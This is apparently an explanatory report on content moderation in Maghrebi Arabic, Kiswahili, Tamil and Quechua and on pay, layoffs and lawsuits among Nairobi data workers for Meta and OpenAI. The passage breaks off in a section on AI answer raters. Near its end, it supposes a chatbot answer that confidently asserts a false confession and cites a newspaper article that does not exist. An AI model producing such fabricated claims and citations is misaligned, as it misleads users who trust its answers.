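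Whether AI beats human reviewers by 13% matters little in languages that never had moderators. Even a mediocre system could find threats in those languages that nobody at Meta would otherwise have read. It could also wrongly remove posts in a language where Meta had rarely removed any. Meta needs people who speak the language to notice those mistakes, and it has found many of its reviewers through the outside suppliers it now plans to use less.

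## Moderation in Maghrebi Arabic, Kiswahili, Tamil and Quechua

For languages spoken mainly outside the EU, most of the evidence on moderation comes from moderators, company staff and users. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights nonprofit in Washington, spent 18 months interviewing and surveying these groups in North Africa, East Africa, South Asia and the Andes. *Content Moderation in the Global South* (Elswah, Bhatia and Thakur, 2025) compares the results for four low-resource languages, which have too little good digital text to train reliable AI tools, however many people speak them.

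| Language | Speakers | Countries studied | Users surveyed | Interviews | Users who had lost a post or had one restricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maghrebi Arabic | About 100 million | Morocco, Algeria, Tunisia | 111 | 14 | 41% |
| Kiswahili (Swahili) | About 80 million | Kenya, Tanzania | 143 | 23 | 22% |
| Tamil | About 80 million | India, Sri Lanka | 147 | 17 | 58% |
| Quechua | About 10 million | Peru, Ecuador, Bolivia | 161 | 15 | 42% |

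The 562 survey respondents don't represent all speakers of these languages. Local digital rights groups distributed the online survey to frequent social media users, who received $10 for taking part. Most of the Maghrebi respondents were women aged 25 to 35, and 47% of the group lived in Tunisia, where the partner organisation is based. Of the Quechua speakers, 85% had a university degree. People who follow digital rights groups may post about politics more than others do, and people who have had a post removed have a reason to answer. So the 58% for Tamil probably differs from the rate among all Tamil users.

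The survey also can't show how many removals were mistakes, because nobody compared the removed posts with the platforms' rules. Of 83 Tamil speakers who gave a reason why their post was removed, 55 thought the platform wanted to silence them and 12 said they had broken a rule. Only one thought the platform didn't understand the language.

The 69 interviews are better evidence of how companies organise the work, since many of the interviewees had done that work themselves. But few interviews come from each workplace, and only six were with Arabic-speaking moderators. The interviewees are also anonymous, so outsiders can't check their accounts.

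### Arabic dialects in Tunisia and Morocco

The outsourcing firm Teleperformance employs moderators of Maghrebi Arabic in Tunisia and Morocco, and its US rival Concentrix employs some in Tunisia. TikTok is a client of both. Moderators earn the equivalent of $400 to $600 a month, plus a possible $100 bonus, according to *Moderating Maghrebi Arabic Content on Social Media* (Elswah, 2024). One TikTok moderator reviewed about 170 videos a day and had between 20 seconds and a minute for each.

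More than 400 million people in 22 countries speak Arabic, and the firms give their moderators posts from any of those countries. The dialects differ enough to cause mistakes. For example, *qar'a* means a bottle of water in Algeria and a pumpkin in Tunisia. Recruits take a dialect test, but moderators described it as easy. One said that knowledge of dialects hadn't been a hiring criterion at first, and that most of the errors came from not understanding the language.

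### Kiswahili in Nairobi

In Kenya, Sama moderated posts for Meta from 2019 until January 2023, when it gave up the contract after international criticism of how it treated its moderators. Majorel briefly took over the work and has also moderated for TikTok since 2023. Teleperformance later bought Majorel. Some interviewees believe Meta has moved its moderation from Kenya to Ghana, but nobody has officially confirmed this.

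Tanzania has more Kiswahili speakers than any other country, but the Nairobi firms hired almost only Kenyans. *Moderating Kiswahili Content on Social Media* (Elswah, 2024) gives the example of *shoga*, which can mean "friend" in Tanzania but more often means "gay" in Kenya. A Kenyan moderator could therefore mistake a friendly Tanzanian greeting for an insult.

Moderators who didn't understand a Tanzanian post could ask a quality analyst, but the analyst was also Kenyan. A former moderator said the analysts would tell them to make a decision and discuss it later in training. If the decision was wrong, the moderator's score went down.

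Meta also gave its Kiswahili moderators English posts from Norway, the United States, South Africa and Zimbabwe. They had to decide on each one, even when they knew little about the country.

Kiswahili speakers had the best experience of the four groups when they reported posts. About 46% of those who reported something said the platform took action, while about 63% of Tamil speakers who did so said reporting didn't help. Having a moderation team in the region may explain part of the difference, but the samples are too small and too different to prove it. Personal contacts also mattered. A Tanzanian woman reported a Facebook account impersonating a relative and waited a month without result. She then emailed someone she knew at Meta, and the account was gone in under two hours.

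### Tamil through English

The researchers couldn't identify any outsourcing firm that moderates Tamil. Staff at US platforms said moderation there depends little on Tamil speakers. Software translates some posts into English, and reviewers don't always know the original language. Even when a company employs native Tamil speakers, it may assign them other posts, while a post from South Asia may go to a reviewer in Europe, the Middle East or Africa. A former policy lead said the company checked mostly during crises whether it had enough staff for a language.

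If someone posts a fake video of a politician's confession with a Tamil caption, the reviewer may see only a rough English translation. Without knowing the original language, the reviewer may not realise which country's politics to look up.

In *Moderating Tamil Content on Social Media* (Bhatia and Elswah, 2025), a Tamil journalist said platforms sometimes removed misogynist slurs but never caste slurs in Tamil. When the journalist posted a screenshot of abuse, the platform removed the screenshot but left the abuse online. The Indian group Tattle publishes a slur list with over 600 terms in Indian languages, including Tamil, which anyone can use to train a filter. Bhatia and Elswah couldn't establish whether platforms use it.

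Sri Lankan Tamils described the opposite problem, in which platforms removed their posts. Some had posted newspaper clippings from the 1980s that mentioned the Liberation Tigers of Tamil Eelam, a separatist group that was defeated in the civil war in 2009 and that many governments have listed as terrorist. One interviewee's friend had posted a photo of people holding gloriosa lilies, a flower associated with the Tamil nationalist movement. Software that matches words or images without accounting for context could have caused these removals, but Sri Lankan authorities also ask platforms to take posts down, and the platforms didn't tell the users which reason applied.

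### Quechua through Spanish

Quechua is a family of Indigenous languages, and some of its varieties differ greatly. Teleperformance moderates Quechua content in Peru. One major platform only brought in moderators who speak Indigenous languages a few years ago, and they also have to review Spanish posts from across South America.

These moderators applied platform rules that had been translated from English to Spanish and then to Quechua. In *Our Content Should Be Treated Differently* (Thakur, 2026), a former moderator says that hatred in Indigenous languages is usually expressed in a phrase, while the company looked for single words. When a Spanish term had no Quechua equivalent, moderators had to write a report explaining why a different expression broke the same rule.

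Some users post in Quechua to say things they expect platforms to remove in Spanish. This can protect political speech, but it also protects abusers. One Quechua content creator said platforms block certain abusive words in Spanish and English but not in Quechua. She tries to filter the Quechua words out of her comments herself, which is unpaid moderation work.

Posting in Quechua may offer less protection than these users hope, since 42% of the Quechua speakers surveyed had had a post removed or restricted. But many of them also post in Spanish, and the survey had no question about which language the removed or restricted posts were in.

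### One rulebook, regional rules or local moderators

Meta, X and YouTube apply nearly the same rules everywhere. It is easier for moderators to learn one set of rules, and company staff say this also makes it harder for governments to demand special treatment. But the rules are not neutral. A former Meta employee told Elswah that the company built its list of dangerous organisations mainly from US, EU and British government lists. Moderators in several regions also said their training relied on Western examples, such as posts from US celebrities' pages.

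TikTok adjusts some of its rules by region or country. It divided the Middle East and North Africa into three groups of countries, two of which it later merged. Moderators had to remove a video of a woman in short sleeves if it came from the Gulf but could leave it up if it came from Tunisia. TikTok allowed videos showing khat, a leaf chewed as a stimulant, in Kenya, where it is a cash crop, but not in Tanzania.

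Regional rules can fit local customs better, but they make it harder for users to challenge those customs, such as those on women's clothing and gay rights. The rules also confused moderators, some of whom wrote their own guide for new colleagues. And they don't help moderators understand unfamiliar dialects. TikTok gave a Tunisian moderator separate rules for the Gulf, but the moderator still didn't know enough to understand a Gulf dialect.

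In 2024, Elswah found that JamiiForums, a Tanzanian discussion site founded in 2006, instead assigned posts to moderators from the country where the posts originated, so Rwandans reviewed posts from Rwanda. Software removed spam and insults and hid posts that many users had reported, but a moderator made the final decision on the hidden posts. A team member said JamiiForums refused many government requests to delete posts because its moderators knew the local context and understood why officials had complained.

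Digital rights activists praised this system, but nobody has published its error rate. JamiiForums had only about three million daily users, and Elswah and colleagues question whether a much larger platform could copy its system.

Hiring Tanzanian moderators is probably harder than sending them the right posts. Meta's system already showed its moderators in Nairobi which country a post came from, so it could presumably have sent Tanzanian posts to Tanzanians. Elswah and colleagues report that outsourcing firms hire locally to avoid visa problems. But a Kenyan digital rights advocate said Kenya's immigration rules make it fairly easy to bring in workers from other African countries, and that this was one reason platforms chose Nairobi. If the advocate is right, the firms could have hired Tanzanians but didn't think it was worth the trouble.

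### Why software makes more mistakes in these languages

Classifiers, the filters that learn from labelled posts, need many examples of how people write online. In low-resource languages, much of the available text comes from a few sources, such as religious books and Wikipedia. Tamil collections contain many government documents and works of classical literature, while people on social media write spoken Tamil, often in Latin letters and mixed with English. A classifier trained on formal Tamil may therefore have trouble with a phrase like *super-a-irukku*, which means something is great.

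The other languages cause similar problems. Arabic speakers often write in Latin letters and numerals, a style called Arabizi. Young Kenyans use Sheng, a variety of Kiswahili that constantly takes new words from songs and memes, so labelled examples go out of date quickly. Tamil can join several parts into one long word, and no collection of text will contain every combination.

Developers try to fill the gaps with multilingual models, which apply patterns learned from languages with a lot of text, mainly English, to languages with less. This works best when people express the same idea in similar ways, and it helps less with a caste slur that has no English equivalent. For *Think Outside the Data*, Shahid, Elswah and Vashistha (2025) interviewed 22 AI experts who work on detecting harmful posts in the same four languages. Thakur cites their study as evidence that models perform poorly on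 complex word forms and mixed languages.

Mislabelled data makes the problem worse. Companies that prepare Arabic training data often let any Arabic speaker label any dialect. Moderators' decisions also train the software, so it can copy a Kenyan moderator's misunderstanding of a Tanzanian phrase. Hiring people who know the dialect they are judging would therefore improve both human and automated decisions.

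Users also try to fool the software. Some Arabic speakers leave the dots off letters, which people can still read, or use a watermelon emoji to refer to Palestine. Developers retrain their models to catch these tricks, and users invent new ones.

Companies may not notice how often their software fails because they often test it on examples machine-translated from English. These tests contain the insults English speakers use, so a model could do well on one in Tamil and still miss most Tamil caste slurs.

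### Moderation by translation

Translating every post into English would let a company use one team and one classifier for all languages, but a bad translation can hide a threat. Leung's *Digital Multilingualism and Platform Governance* describes a Burmese post on Facebook that called for the killing of all "kalars", a slur used against Muslims in Myanmar. Facebook's software translated it as "I shouldn't have a rainbow in Myanmar". In 2015 Facebook had four Burmese-speaking moderators, in Manila and Dublin, for 7.3 million active users in Myanmar. Burmese was unusually hard for software at the time because its fonts didn't switch to Unicode, the global standard for digital text, until 2019.

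More recently, in *Linguistic Inequity in Facebook Content Moderation*, Lien and Vishwanath tested whether translation changes how people judge a post. They took four Mandarin posts from a leaked Facebook document, along with the Google Translate versions Facebook had used. They showed the originals to Mandarin speakers in Taiwan and the translations to people in the United States. Both groups judged whether each post broke rules on hate speech, violence, nudity or sexual solicitation.

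| What the post meant | Machine translation | Who more often saw a violation | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| You go die | Monkey | Mandarin readers | Yes |
| Devious woman | Thief | Mandarin readers | Yes |
| Members of a *zhentou* (temple parade troupe) are hooligans when they undress | When you don't have clothes, you're basically a thug | Mandarin readers | No |
| Dead Chung's fans | Die loyal fans | English readers | Yes |

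Two translations made an insult look significantly milder, and one made a post look worse. Translation can therefore lead moderators to miss abuse or to remove posts they would otherwise have left online.

The experiment can't show how much of the difference came from translation, because no group read an accurate English version. People in Taiwan and the United States may also disagree about what counts as hate speech. The US respondents seem to have answered less carefully. Lien and Vishwanath excluded anyone who objected to at least two harmless posts, such as a birthday greeting, which removed 36% of the English readers and 12% of the Mandarin readers. The final groups had 175 and 88 people.

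Four borderline posts are also too few to calculate how often Facebook's translations mislead its reviewers. But translation errors are probably more common in Tamil and Quechua than in Mandarin, because Mandarin has far more digital text.

### Have newer models narrowed the gap?

Lien and Vishwanath also cite an internal Facebook analysis, reported in 2021, in which the company's algorithms for detecting terrorist content in Arabic were wrong 77% of the time in the Middle East and North Africa. This is probably the share of flagged posts that were flagged wrongly, because a filter that misjudged 77% of all posts would be useless.

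Thakur's 2026 study shows how hard it is for outsiders to measure abuse in a low-resource language. He trained a classifier on English and Spanish examples of abuse against women and tested it on 1,233 comments, of which it labelled 69% correctly. He then used it on 28,625 comments under videos by six Quechua women. It flagged 15.3% of them as abusive, but 31% of the comments were wholly or mostly in Quechua, and Thakur didn't trust its labels on those. When he counted only Spanish and English comments that the classifier labelled with at least 70% confidence, the share fell to 5.9%.

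Even the lower figure is uncertain. Most of the comments in its largest category, "misogynistic threats", were questions about where the woman lived or was at the time, which could come from a stalker or a fan. The platforms may also have removed the worst comments before he collected the data. So his study gives no reliable rate of abuse in Quechua and doesn't show how accurate the platforms' own software is.

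None of these researchers tested the large language models that platforms now use. Thakur's classifier was based on XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual model from 2019, and Elswah and colleagues finished their interviews in April 2025. By then, companies had begun using large language models on Quechua posts, which surprised many of the specialists the researchers consulted. Models have improved a lot since, and they probably understand mixed or misspelled Tamil much better than the older classifiers. But Meta's claim that its AI makes 13% fewer mistakes than people is an average that doesn't show the results for individual languages.

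Better models also don't necessarily narrow the relative gap with English. Suppose a new model cuts mistakes from 10 to 4 per 100 posts in English and from 30 to 20 in Tamil. Tamil users are better off, and the difference has fallen from 20 mistakes per 100 posts to 16. But a Tamil post used to be three times as likely as an English one to get a wrong decision, and now it is five times as likely.

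A fair test would use posts that people wrote in each language, including mixed and informal ones, and judges who speak the same dialect as the author. Language researchers in all four regions have already collected some of this material, often with students and friends labelling it for little or no pay. Many of these researchers told Elswah and colleagues that technology companies rarely use their work.

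## Data workers in Nairobi

Kiswahili moderation is a small part of the data work done in Nairobi. Workers there have reviewed Facebook posts from across Africa, labelled abusive text for OpenAI and described video from Meta's smart glasses. A lot is known about their pay and contracts because former workers have sued, helped run surveys and used European law to obtain their own files.

### Why the work came to Nairobi

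Kenya has many young graduates who speak English and have good internet access but can't find jobs. Kinyua (2026) says in *Human Capital* that this gives technology companies "cheap, quality labor". She is the founding president of the Data Labelers Association, a Kenyan workers' group.

Donors helped to build the industry. Sama started in 2008 as Samasource, a social enterprise based in San Francisco. It hired young people from poor neighbourhoods to do digital work for foreign clients, a model known as impact sourcing. According to *IFC Checked Sama's Fire Exits. Nobody Checked the Client Exit* (Vota, 2026), the Rockefeller Foundation gave Samasource's Kenyan operation about $1.6 million between 2009 and 2015. In 2017 the company said donors had heavily subsidised it for eight years. Charitable money therefore helped to train workers whom some of the world's richest companies then hired.

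The government also wanted these jobs. President William Ruto has promised a million jobs in online services, according to Fairwork (2025), a project that scores working conditions at outsourcing firms.

Meta first hired Sama in 2017 to label data, and added moderation in 2019. *In Nairobi's Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech* (Hellerstein, 2023) reports that Sama then did most of Facebook's moderation for Africa. Sama recruited moderators from several African countries for this work. By 2025 it had left moderation but still employed more than 3,000 people in Kenya, and its clients had included Microsoft, Walmart and NASA. Teleperformance, which bought Sama's successor Majorel, has clients including TikTok and Meta. Some of its Nairobi staff also answer calls for the online clothes shop Zalando.

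Other data workers in Kenya find tasks through CloudFactory, an outsourcing firm, or through online platforms, which can disappear suddenly. *Auditing African Content Moderators' Working Conditions* (Tighanimine, Pidoux and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that Scale AI stopped operating in Kenya and Nigeria without warning its workers or paying them.

### What OpenAI paid and what workers took home

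In 2021, OpenAI agreed to pay Sama about $200,000 in total under three contracts, at $12.50 for each hour of work. Sama was to label passages describing sexual abuse, violence and hate speech, which OpenAI would use to train a filter to keep such text out of ChatGPT's answers. Clients' prices rarely become public, but TIME magazine published the terms of these contracts in January 2023.

| Who received it | Amount per hour | Share of OpenAI's price |
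|---|---|---|
| Sama, from OpenAI | $12.50 | 100% |
| Lowest-paid labellers, after tax, according to TIME | $1.32 | 11% |
| Senior staff who checked the labels, after tax, according to TIME | Up to $2.00 | 16% |
| Workers on the project, after tax, according to Sama | $1.46 to $3.74 | 12% to 30% |

Sama told TIME that, besides wages, the $12.50 hourly rate covered its infrastructure, benefits, quality analysts and team leaders, and the workers paid tax out of their gross wages. Sama's margin is unknown. If OpenAI had spent the whole $200,000 at that rate, it would have bought 16,000 hours of work, and on TIME's figures the workers would have taken home between $21,000 and $32,000.

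Sama dropped the work in early 2022, months before the contracts were due to end. Vota writes that most of the roughly three dozen people on the project moved to lower-paid tasks and others lost their jobs. Ending the work early protected the workers from harmful text but reduced their income.

These rates are now about five years old. More recent figures are for monthly pay, and each one covers a different group.

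| Workers | Date | Monthly pay in Kenyan shillings | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two of Sama's Facebook moderators | Before 2023 | 60,000, including a 20,000 allowance | Tighanimine and colleagues |
| Two Teleperformance workers | Contracts obtained in 2024 and 2025 | 30,000 and 36,000 | Tighanimine and colleagues |
| Sama's lowest-paid full-time staff | From August 2025 | 30,805 | Fairwork |
| Men in a survey of data workers | Spring 2026 | 26,107 on average | WageIndicator |
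| Women in the same survey | Spring 2026 | 21,850 on average | WageIndicator |

Sama's minimum monthly salary of 30,805 shillings was worth about $238, or about $1.22 an hour before tax for a 45-hour week. That is slightly less in dollars than the lowest-paid OpenAI labellers took home after tax four years earlier. Many of Sama's staff earned more than the minimum, and the OpenAI labellers' pay included bonuses, so the comparison doesn't show that typical pay fell. But the lowest wages in the industry that helped build ChatGPT have not visibly risen with its commercial success.

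### Video from smart glasses

In late February 2026, two Swedish newspapers, Svenska Dagbladet and Göteborgs-Posten, reported that Sama's annotators in Nairobi were watching video recorded with Meta's Ray-Ban smart glasses. The annotators described what they saw to train Meta's AI to interpret scenes. They told the newspapers that some clips showed people having sex, undressing, using the toilet or handling bank details. The workers could see faces and documents, according to The Next Web's *Meta cancelled the contract*. Meta's privacy policy says it trains AI on footage from users who agree to share their data, but bystanders in that footage have not agreed to this.

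Less than two months later, Meta ended the contract. On 16 April Sama sent redundancy notices to 1,108 people, about a third of its Kenyan workforce. Most of them worked on the Meta project.

The Oversight Lab, a Kenyan organisation that represents technology workers in court, said the workers Sama was laying off had six days' notice, Booth (2026) reported in the Guardian. Sama said it was following the redundancy section of Kenya's Employment Act and would offer counselling and help finding new work, according to TechCabal's *Sama to lay off over 1,100 Kenyan workers after Meta contract ends*.

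The companies disagree about why the contract ended. Meta said Sama did not meet its standards, but would not say which standards or when it had reached that conclusion. Sama said nobody had told it about any failure and that it had tried to persuade Meta to save the jobs. Naftali Wambalo, a co-founder of the Africa Tech Workers Movement, accused Meta of punishing the workers for speaking to journalists and said it was really enforcing "standards of secrecy".

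The timing fits Wambalo's accusation but doesn't prove it. Meta may have blamed Sama for letting confidential video become a news story, which the workers would see as retaliation even if Meta considered the leak a breach of standards. Meta may also have wanted to cut costs, since it had announced four weeks earlier that it would rely less on outside suppliers for moderation. Meta could clear up much of this by publishing the standard it applied and when it found the failure.

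Regulators have mostly focused on the people in the videos. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office wrote to Meta in early March to ask how it handles the footage. Kenya's data protection commissioner announced an investigation, and a US law firm sued Meta on behalf of consumers, arguing that it had falsely advertised the glasses as "designed for privacy". Even if all of these efforts succeed, they could improve privacy for people who own the glasses without helping the annotators who reported the problem.

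On 9 November, Perrigo (2026) reported in *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* that Sama had told its creditors it was closing down and selling its assets. Sama blamed the lawsuits against it. That explanation is probably incomplete, because the company had also just lost the client that supported about a third of its Kenyan jobs.

Sama's smart-glasses work did not involve checking claims or posts, and the company had stopped moderating content in 2023. Its closure therefore directly removes very little of Africa's moderation capacity, but Nairobi loses its largest known employer of people trained to do this kind of work.

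### Fairwork's scores for Sama

Fairwork scores companies out of ten, with up to two points each for pay, conditions, contracts, management and worker representation. Its researchers first assessed Sama in 2023, at the company's invitation, and found no evidence to award it any points. Sama then supplied more documents and promised 24 changes, which raised its score to 5, but the score fell to 3 in 2025.

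| Principle | 2023, after Sama's promises | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | 2 | 1 |
| Conditions | 2 | 1 |
| Contracts | 1 | 1 |
| Management | 0 | 0 |
| Representation | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 5 | 3 |

Conditions for workers may have improved a little even though Sama's Fairwork score fell. In 2023 Fairwork gave points for some changes that Sama had only promised. Two years later it counted only changes that Sama had carried out, and it could not confirm seven of the 24.

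Sama lost one point over its definition of a living wage. It said it followed the Anker method, a standard way of working out what a family needs for a decent life, but it left dependants out of the food costs, which are usually the largest expense in a poor household. It lost the other point because workers on casual contracts did not get the same leave and health insurance as those on fixed-term contracts.

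Fairwork's evidence also has gaps. Sama refused to let the researchers visit its offices or survey all its staff, so they recruited 32 current and recent workers through unions, academics and social media. People with complaints were probably more likely to volunteer. But Sama could see the provisional findings and send evidence against them, and outside reviewers scored the evidence separately.

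### Waiting "on the bench"

Several of these workers described being "benched" when a contract ended, meaning that they stopped receiving wages and benefits while they waited for Sama to call them back. AlgorithmWatch's *How Algorithmic Systems Govern Kenya's Content Moderators* (2026) describes the same practice at an unnamed US outsourcing firm in Nairobi. One former moderator was benched for months at a time, and another was never called back. The article draws on interviews and a survey shared in workers' Telegram and WhatsApp groups, but does not give the number of survey respondents.

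These accounts can't show how common benching is, but they leave little doubt that it happens. Sama's own leave policy has a rule for workers "returning from the bench", which Fairwork lists among the company's recent changes.

Benching moves the risk of a gap between contracts from the company to the worker. Workers told Fairwork that fear of the bench made them work longer hours and avoid raising problems. Moderators told AlgorithmWatch that software adds to the pressure because their scores for speed and accuracy affect their bonuses, shifts and chances of contract renewal. Aman, a moderator from Ethiopia's Tigray region, had to judge posts about the war there. The software often sent him ambiguous posts, which he said hurt his scores and bonus.

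### A survey taken during the layoffs

The WageIndicator Foundation, which collects data on wages, designed a survey of Kenyan data workers with the Data Labelers Association. Its *Life After Meta* (2026) presents the first results. The survey received 57 complete replies, about equally from men and women. Most respondents had a bachelor's degree, and their average age was around 27.

After WageIndicator adjusted for hours, 94% of the women and 72% of the men earned at least the minimum wage for similar jobs. Two in ten men and none of the women reached its Living Tariff, which adds the costs that self-employed people cover themselves, such as insurance, internet and electricity, to the cost of living.

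Each group has fewer than 30 people, so two in ten men means only five or six people, and a single reply changes the men's percentages by more than three points. The average earnings in the pay table above come from each worker's main platform or employer and don't account for hours, so it's hard to say how much of the gap of about 4,300 shillings between men and women comes from lower pay and how much from shorter hours. Joan Kinyua says women earn less for the same work, and that "there's nobody to question it."

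The survey is better evidence on unpaid time. Women averaged 20 unpaid hours a month, and 28% of the men had spent unpaid time on training, paperwork or finding clients. Some had also worked 229 paid hours in a month, about 53 a week.

Nine in ten respondents were worried about their future, but WageIndicator surveyed them just as Sama was dismissing more than 1,000 people, so the share would probably be lower in a calmer year. The Data Labelers Association also helped find the respondents, and people who join a workers' group may have had worse experiences than other workers.

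### Contracts obtained through European law

Many moderators have never had a copy of their contract. To get some of these contracts, Tighanimine and colleagues used the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which entitles people to a copy of the personal data an organisation holds about them. The law can cover people in Africa if the company handling their data operates in the EU. Teleperformance has its headquarters in Paris, and Sama had an office in the Netherlands.

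Three former moderators sent requests to Teleperformance in Kenya, and two others, now based in Nigeria, sent requests to Sama. The process took from November 2024 to March 2025, although companies normally have to answer within a month. Teleperformance sent one moderator a link that did not work, and offered all three access to payslips through accounts that two of them could no longer open. Four of the five moderators got a contract or appointment letter.

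The documents show why moderators are hard to count. Teleperformance had hired two of the three workers as "customer service" or "customer representative" staff. One of them moderated posts, though a recruiter had said the job was only translation. One Sama worker's description of duties mentioned helping "our community" but did not use the words "content moderation" or mention violent or sexual material.

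Both firms could also change workers' shifts and place of work, and both tied part of the pay to targets that the contracts did not specify. Sama renewed one worker's contract for a single week. Its confidentiality agreements covered information about employees and company operations, and lasted for five years after the job ended. A former moderator who told a newspaper about working hours could therefore face a court order.

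The five workers in the study can't represent thousands of others, and all five are co-authors and members of the African Content Moderators Union. But their case rests on documents supplied by the companies as well as on their own memories. Other workers can send the same requests to check whether these contracts are unusual.

### Psychological harm

The best-known figure on harm comes from clinical assessments of 144 Facebook moderators. The Next Web reports that 81% had severe or extremely severe symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder. That is an alarming number of ill people, but it is weak evidence about the average moderator, because the 144 were not a random sample and those with symptoms had more reason to come forward. There was also no comparison group of Kenyans with similar backgrounds, and some of the moderators had fled wars before they worked for Sama.

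The problem extends beyond one company or country. In *Scroll. Click. Suffer.*, the labour rights group Equidem documented psychological harm among moderators and data labellers in Kenya, Ghana and Colombia. In *Mass layoffs in Kenya raise serious concerns*, Equidem links the harm to insecure work and accuses Meta of cutting ties with a contractor instead of correcting it. Workers' testimony can show that similar problems occur in all three countries, but not how many people have them.

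Annotation is usually less distressing than moderation, and Sama gave this as a reason for concentrating on annotation after 2023. But annotation can also be distressing, as the smart-glasses videos showed. How disturbing the work is depends on what the client sends, so an annotator can't tell from the job title.

### What the jobs did for workers

The best argument for these jobs comes from a randomised trial by the economists David Atkin and Antoinette Schoar. It involved 1,115 young people in Nairobi who had applied for Sama's training course in AI work. Some got the training and a referral for a job at Sama, some got only the training, and a comparison group got neither. Vota summarises the results after about two and a half years.

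| Group | Monthly earnings against the comparison group | Unemployment |
|---|---|---|
| Training and a job referral | 37% higher (60% higher for women) | 10 percentage points lower |
| Training only | No gain | No gain |

Referrals were assigned at random, so the difference can't be explained by Sama picking the most able applicants. Pay at its Nairobi centre was about $301 a month with benefits, or 2.5 times Kenya's formal minimum wage. The trial doesn't contradict Fairwork or WageIndicator, because workers can earn far more than they would elsewhere and still not earn enough to support a family.

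The training made no difference without the job. That weakens Sama's original promise that workers would gain skills and move on to something better. Participants who left Sama still earned more at the end of the study, but they had chosen to leave or lost their jobs for particular reasons, so they may differ from those who stayed. Edwin Mwaura, who has labelled data for eight years, told WageIndicator that ordinary employers don't value his experience. A worker quoted by AlgorithmWatch had many CVs tailored to online tasks but, in effect, "no CV".

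The trial also took place while Sama was hiring for a large client. People left one at a time, and nobody has measured what happened to the 1,108 who started looking for work in the same month. If the benefits depend on having the job, they may end when the job does. Vota, who promoted impact sourcing in 2011, now argues that its funders never accounted for the risk that one client would leave.

Few of the workers want the jobs to disappear. Those who spoke to AlgorithmWatch asked for better treatment, and Mwaura said the technology companies "are providing us with work".

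### The lawsuits against Meta and Sama

Two cases brought by former Facebook moderators have been in Kenya's labour court for years. Daniel Motaung, a South African who tried to organise a union at Sama in 2019, sued Meta and Sama in 2022. He alleges that misleading job advertisements drew people from other countries into traumatic work, which his lawyers call forced labour and human trafficking. Sama says it dismissed him for bullying and coercing colleagues, and it has called his allegations inaccurate.

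About 185 moderators brought the second case in 2023, after Sama stopped doing content moderation and dismissed them. They say the dismissals were unlawful and that Meta told Majorel not to hire anyone from Sama, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Their lawyers are asking for $1.6 billion, or about $8.6 million each.

Meta's main defence was that a Kenyan court couldn't judge it because it isn't registered in Kenya and did not employ the moderators. In June 2023 a judge called Facebook their "true employer", according to *Huge ruling in Kenyan court threatens global model of outsourced content moderation* (2023) by Foxglove, a British campaign group that supports the moderators. In December 2023 a judge rejected the claim that Meta was in contempt of court for not paying the moderators, according to JURIST's *Kenya judge dismisses contempt of court charges against Meta*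 (2023). But in September 2024 the Court of Appeal confirmed that workers can sue Meta in Kenya.

The labour court was due to rule on both cases on 12 February 2026 but postponed its decisions, allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026) reported. In late April, 11 days after Sama announced its 1,108 redundancies, Ground News' *Kenya* (2026) reported that the court had ruled in favour of 187 former moderators. The dispute continued into November, when the Oversight Lab was still calling for compensation for data workers, according to Ngugi's *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators* (2026).

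Other moderators have since sued. Muthoni's *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims* describes a claim for 120 million shillings (roughly $930,000) per person.

The Nairobi office also exposed Meta to a lawsuit unrelated to employment. Two Ethiopians and the Katiba Institute, a Kenyan legal organisation, accuse Meta of amplifying hatred during the Tigray war. One of the Ethiopians' fathers, a chemistry professor, was murdered after Facebook posts singled him out. Meta again argued that the case didn't belong in Kenya. The High Court disagreed, because Facebook posts were being reviewed in Nairobi when the case was filed in December 2022 (Gathimba, 2026, *Meta Returns to Kenya’s High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia*). Sama stopped that work three months later. The case was due back in court on 12 November 2026 for a hearing on new evidence.

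The ruling lets people harmed by Facebook posts sue much closer to home than California. It also gives platforms a reason to keep their moderators out of countries where they don't want to be sued.

### Workers' groups and Kenyan law

More than 150 people who had worked on Meta, TikTok and OpenAI projects formed the first African union of content moderators in May 2023. The Data Labelers Association now has 1,100 members, and its vice-president says it trained around 30,000 workers in six months. Its leaders credit public pressure with some small gains, such as CloudFactory's three- and six-month contracts for new projects. Sama adopted a policy on the right to unionise after Fairwork's first assessment but never recognised a union. Some workers said they were still afraid to organise.

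The government has sided with the outsourcing firms. In November 2024, two months after the Court of Appeal's decision, the Senate's majority leader proposed a law that would let workers bring employment claims only against the outsourcing firm, such as Sama, and not against its client. The following month President Ruto told a public meeting that Sama had been about to move most of its work to Uganda because of its legal troubles, and promised that "nobody will take you to court again on any matter." Meta has denied lobbying for the change, according to SOMO's *Kenya*, an analysis of how large technology companies influence law.

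Kinyua said in February 2026 that the law had passed. Fairwork and SOMO both treat it as a proposal, and they are more likely to be right because they describe its progress in detail. Thirty-five technology workers have petitioned the courts to stop it, arguing that the Senate never consulted the public.

The government's fear of losing jobs is reasonable. SOMO cites a media investigation that found Meta's moderation had moved to Ghana after the Kenyan lawsuits, and Sama blamed lawsuits for its closure. But Meta's contractors also cut thousands of jobs in Barcelona and Dublin, where workers have strong legal protection that their governments did not try to weaken. Shielding Meta from Kenyan courts might have kept some work in Nairobi for longer, but Meta could still have ended a contract whenever it chose.

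Kenyan courts may be making sudden layoffs harder. *Kenya court says restructuring alone cannot justify layoffs* (Ndege, 2026) reports a July 2026 ruling that restructuring alone doesn't justify them. The ruling helps workers only if their employer can still pay what it owes. Sama's former workers now have to claim against a company that is selling its assets, and if the proposed law applied to them, they could not turn to Meta for whatever Sama couldn't pay.

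## People who rate AI answers in the United States, Latin America and the Philippines

Raters judge the AI answers that reach users, whereas Sama's labellers in Nairobi taught OpenAI's filter which text to block. The best-documented group of raters works in the United States for Google's contractors. Their job is closest to fact-checking when they judge a chatbot's answer to someone who asked whether a claim is true.

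### Rating one answer

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether the politician in the fake video confessed to taking bribes, and the model drafts two replies. Answer A says that someone altered the footage and links to the original. Answer B says in two polished paragraphs that he confessed, and cites a newspaper article that doesn't exist. In 2025, AWU-CWA and TechEquity surveyed and interviewed US data workers, who described how raters handle tasks like this.

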